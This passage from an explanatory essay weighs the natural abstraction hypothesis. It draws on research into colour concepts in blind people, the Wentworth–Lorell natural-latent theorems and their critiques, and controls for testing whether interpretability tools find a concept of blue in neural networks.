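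To check that the participants weren't just recalling facts, the researchers asked them to imagine objects from an undiscovered island, such as green gems used for power. Both groups again expected colours to be more consistent for natural objects and for artificial objects whose colour has a function. So people who have never seen a colour can know how colour works in general while lacking some particular facts.

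Blind people also know something about how colours relate to one another. According to the *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, they can tell that red is closer to orange than to green. But their judgements don't fully match those of sighted people. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper asked people to rank the similarities between nine hues. When participants were given only the names of the hues, the answers of every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision.

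Colour-blind participants' rankings produced the usual colour circle when they were given colour names, but the circle collapsed along its red–green dimension when they saw the colours themselves. A network that handles both pictures and text could behave the same way, so a researcher who tests only its response to colour words might conclude that it shares a colour space with people when its vision does not.

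Knowing about colour also doesn't guarantee that people use that knowledge. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Other effects are weaker in blind people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people did.

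A researcher looking inside the brain could easily miss what people born blind know about color. The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza's team found that their brains respond to "red" in the same areas as "justice", and that these areas handle information acquired through language (Harvard, 2019). However, *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites evidence that blind people's brains respond differently to "rainbow" and "freedom", so they don't simply treat visual words as abstract ones.

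These findings support the reply's claim that a mind can acquire much of a concept without the corresponding sense. They are weaker evidence that the world itself leads minds to the concept, because blind people learn about colour mainly from language that sighted people shaped. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) cites research in which blind people's colour categories varied much more than sighted people's, apparently depending on their experience of colour words. The closest AI equivalent to a blind person would be a system with a black-and-white camera that has also read what people write about blue, whereas Harwood's second system has only the camera.

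### When one system's variable must be recoverable from another's

Wentworth and Lorell approach the problem mathematically. A natural latent is a variable that meets their two conditions, redundancy and mediation. Suppose that a factory makes blue sheets and yellow sheets in equal numbers. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each see two patches, X₁ and X₂, cut from the same sheet. Each patch may also have specks, which appear independently on half of all patches. Alice explains what she sees with a variable Λ, the colour of the sheet. The conditions are:

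Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. A fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty before it lands. Colour meets the redundancy condition because Alice can learn it from either patch. It also meets the mediation condition, because once she knows the colour, seeing one patch gives her no further information about the other. For a blue sheet, each patch has specks with probability 1/2, and both have specks with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

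The theorem guarantees that Alice's variable can be recovered from any variable Bob uses, as long as his also meets the mediation condition. If Bob's variable left some doubt about the colour, looking at the first patch would remove that doubt and change what he should expect of the second patch. But mediation requires that, given his variable, the first patch carries no information about the second, so his variable must already determine the colour.

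The guarantee also holds only for natural latents. Bob could use the first patch itself, including its specks, or the second patch as his variable. Alice's variable can be recovered from Bob's in both cases only if each patch determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

A single concept doesn't have to be a natural latent for the argument about Bob's doubt to apply. The argument requires only that Alice's variable meet the redundancy condition and Bob's meet the mediation condition. If the two patches also share a weave, colour alone no longer explains everything they have in common, so it isn't a natural latent. The colour of a bike meets only the redundancy condition, but it can still be recovered from any variable that fully explains how patches of the bike are related.

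Real patches rarely determine a colour perfectly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version:

remaining uncertainty ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In their example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start. The second batch usually shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The coin's bias fully explains the connection between the batches, so the mediation error is zero. Someone who knows the bias is therefore uncertain about Carol's result by at most about 0.12 bits.

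The guarantee weakens quickly when the redundancy is poor. Suppose the factory's second patches have faded, so their apparent colour is correct only 90% of the time. If Bob uses the second patch as his variable, 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the sheet's colour remain. If the second patch is correct 99% of the time, only 0.08 bits remain.

The theorem has three main assumptions. Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to everything in X₁ and X₂, they must agree on how to divide what they observe into these parts, and each one's variables must fully explain how the parts are related. A natural latent may also not exist. In the exact case, one exists only if some fact can be read from each part and the parts are otherwise independent.

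Harwood's two cameras violate the first assumption, because only one system observes colour. The researcher could limit X₁ and X₂ to the brightness readings that both systems receive, but then a patch no longer determines whether the sheet is blue, so redundancy fails. The theorem therefore does not imply in either case that the system with the black-and-white camera has a concept of blue.

The theorem doesn't help with Harwood's pixel game either. Each round begins with a random arrangement, and if the pixels are independent, no part of the starting picture reveals anything about another part, so the only natural latent is a constant. A fairer test of whether the world favours certain abstractions would use pictures with some structure, such as ones where each half starts out mostly one colour. If B still ignored the halves, that would be better evidence for Harwood.

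### Criticism of the theorems

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's earlier theorems in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems and Critiques* (2023). They objected that the theorems concerned infinite limits, whereas real abstractions arise in finite systems, and that the definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables. They also found no theorems for several of the main claims, and doubted that the theory had made much progress towards a major empirical test.

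The approximate theorem largely answers the objection about infinite limits. The choice of variables is still a problem, because Alice and Bob have to agree on the two parts. The review's objection about encoding also remains: the theorems concern what information an abstraction contains, not how a system encodes it. Recovering the colour from Bob's variable may take a complicated calculation. If blue meant that exactly one of two numbers was 1, as in an earlier example, the theorem would hold but a linear probe would fail.

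The theorem also does not establish that trained networks will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal reason to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to represent it.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines how much restrictions of this kind matter. A transducer is a model with hidden states that takes in actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. One example alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while it receives "continue", and pauses when it receives "stay". Two states are enough for this, but a version with four states behaves identically. Merging the four states in pairs gives the two-state version.

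Cifuentes proves that two transducers with the same behaviour don't always reduce to a common core in this way. Some simple behaviours have implementations that no such merging connects, even approximately. The result is more favourable for linear transducers, whose states are vectors that change by linear maps. If the behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, all the smallest linear transducers with sufficiently similar behaviour can be mapped to the same one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.

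This matters for networks trained on slightly different data, because their behaviour is never exactly the same. But it supports convergence only if networks contain linear transducers of the smallest possible size, and Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found linear transducers of any size in them. The proofs are therefore consistent with Harwood's point that constraints matter, but they also suggest that the right constraint could make systems converge even if they are not identical.

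### Why a tool might find no blue

Before a missing blue can count for or against the hypothesis, researchers need to know why their tool didn't find it.

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains no information about blue | Fit a flexible probe to the camera's readings for blue and non-blue patches of equal brightness | The probe does no better than chance on new patches |
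| The system had no need for the concept | Train a fresh copy on the same pictures with a task that requires blue | The tool finds blue in the copy |
| The tool misses the form in which the system stores blue | Run the tool on networks into which the researcher has built blue in various forms | The tool misses some of those forms |
| The system really lacks the concept | Run the other three controls, then test shades of blue that were absent from training | The other explanations fail, and the system can't handle the new shades |

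Researchers have to control for the input first, because no tool can find information that never reached the system. In the earlier study, the colour-blind and colour-typical groups failed to align, which is a human example of a mismatch that starts with the senses.

To test whether the system needed blue, the researcher can train two networks with colour cameras, one to sort fruit by colour and the other to sort it by size. If the tool finds blue only in the first, the difference in task is probably the reason. This result would show that the architecture and the pictures were sufficient for learning blue, but not that the second network had a hidden concept of it, because training to sort by colour may have created the concept.

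The hardest explanation to rule out is that the tool missed the concept, because a system can store a concept in many ways. To test the tool, the researcher should build blue into networks at realistic strengths, sometimes along a single direction and sometimes spread over several units in a non-linear pattern. If the tool finds blue in 19 out of 20 such networks, failing to find it in the system under study is fairly strong evidence that the system lacks it, but the same failure is weak evidence if the tool finds blue in only 6. A researcher using sparse autoencoders should also train several from different seeds, since one may contain features that another lacks. The search should cover the whole network, just as a brain scan would have had to look beyond visual areas to find where blind people process "red".

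Behaviour provides another check. If a system correctly sorts blue patches from non-blue ones of equal brightness, information about colour must pass through the layers between its input and output, so a tool that finds none at any of those layers has missed it. But the system may still lack a single concept of blue. It could have a separate rule for each shade, much as Harwood's longer program has a separate rule for each pixel.

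Testing new shades helps to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the researcher leaves out 10 of 50 shades of blue during training, choosing shades that lie between the others. A system with a general concept should handle them, while one with a list of 40 exact shades should fail. Success is less conclusive than failure, because a system with a separate rule for each shade could also succeed if each rule covers neighbouring shades.

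The implications of a real absence depend on how well the system performs. If it does badly on tasks that require blue, a defender of the NAH can reply that it isn't capable enough. Defenders would find it much harder to explain a system that has nothing equivalent to blue but handles a wide range of such tasks as well and as efficiently as its counterpart.

### What would change each side's mind?

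Harwood raised this problem himself in the comments. When he pointed out that many systems don't share abstractions, people agreed but didn't treat it as evidence against the hypothesis, so he asked what would count as strong evidence.

One such observation, according to the reply apparently written by Wentworth, would be a failure to converge among generally capable systems that share an environment but differ in their goals or constraints. The reply's claim about discreteness implies that it would also count against the hypothesis if different systems' concepts were spread along a continuum instead of clustering around a limited set. A different defender told Harwood that a failure of AI systems' representations to converge, when viewed in terms of natural latents, would be evidence against the NAH.

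Harwood asks for an example of an abstraction that systems would still learn if their senses, selection pressure and goals changed. He suspects that he could design a system without any abstraction someone proposes. Readers proposed the counting numbers, "empty" and "full", and "atom", but someone would still have to show that very different systems learn them. Harwood also suggests a theorem that would support a stronger version of the hypothesis: any agent successful at achieving its goals must use a certain set of abstractions.

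He also suggests, from a conversation with a colleague, measuring how much a system's goals must change before its abstractions do. In the pixel game, if A's scoring rule changes for one pixel, "top half" and "bottom half" remain useful, with one exception to remember. A's rule would have to change for 18 pixels to become B's. Most of the roughly 69 billion possible rules of this kind have no short description, so a list of pixels would work about as well as any abstraction. The hypothesis would be more interesting if the same few abstractions remained useful over a large range of realistic goals, even if some contrived goals made them useless.

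In a discussion of the *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, one reader takes a middle position and suggests that natural abstractions make sense only relative to a frame of reference. Systems trained in a narrow world such as chess would probably share many representations, while a strategy game that can be broken down in many ways might produce less agreement. On this view, researchers should report which abstractions are stable across which range of systems, instead of asking whether an abstraction is natural in general.

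Researchers have not yet agreed on a decisive test. Adragna, a research fellow studying the assumptions behind the hypothesis, still lists "What would it take to empirically test the NAH?" among the questions to explore. A useful experiment would compare systems for which the two sides make different predictions. For example, researchers could take equally capable systems with colour cameras and train them in the same world for a wide variety of demanding goals, none of which mentions colour. Harwood would expect their abstractions to differ with their goals, but if the reply is right, they should largely agree. Comparing the two cameras would not distinguish the two views, because both sides expect the system that has only grey pictures to lack blue.
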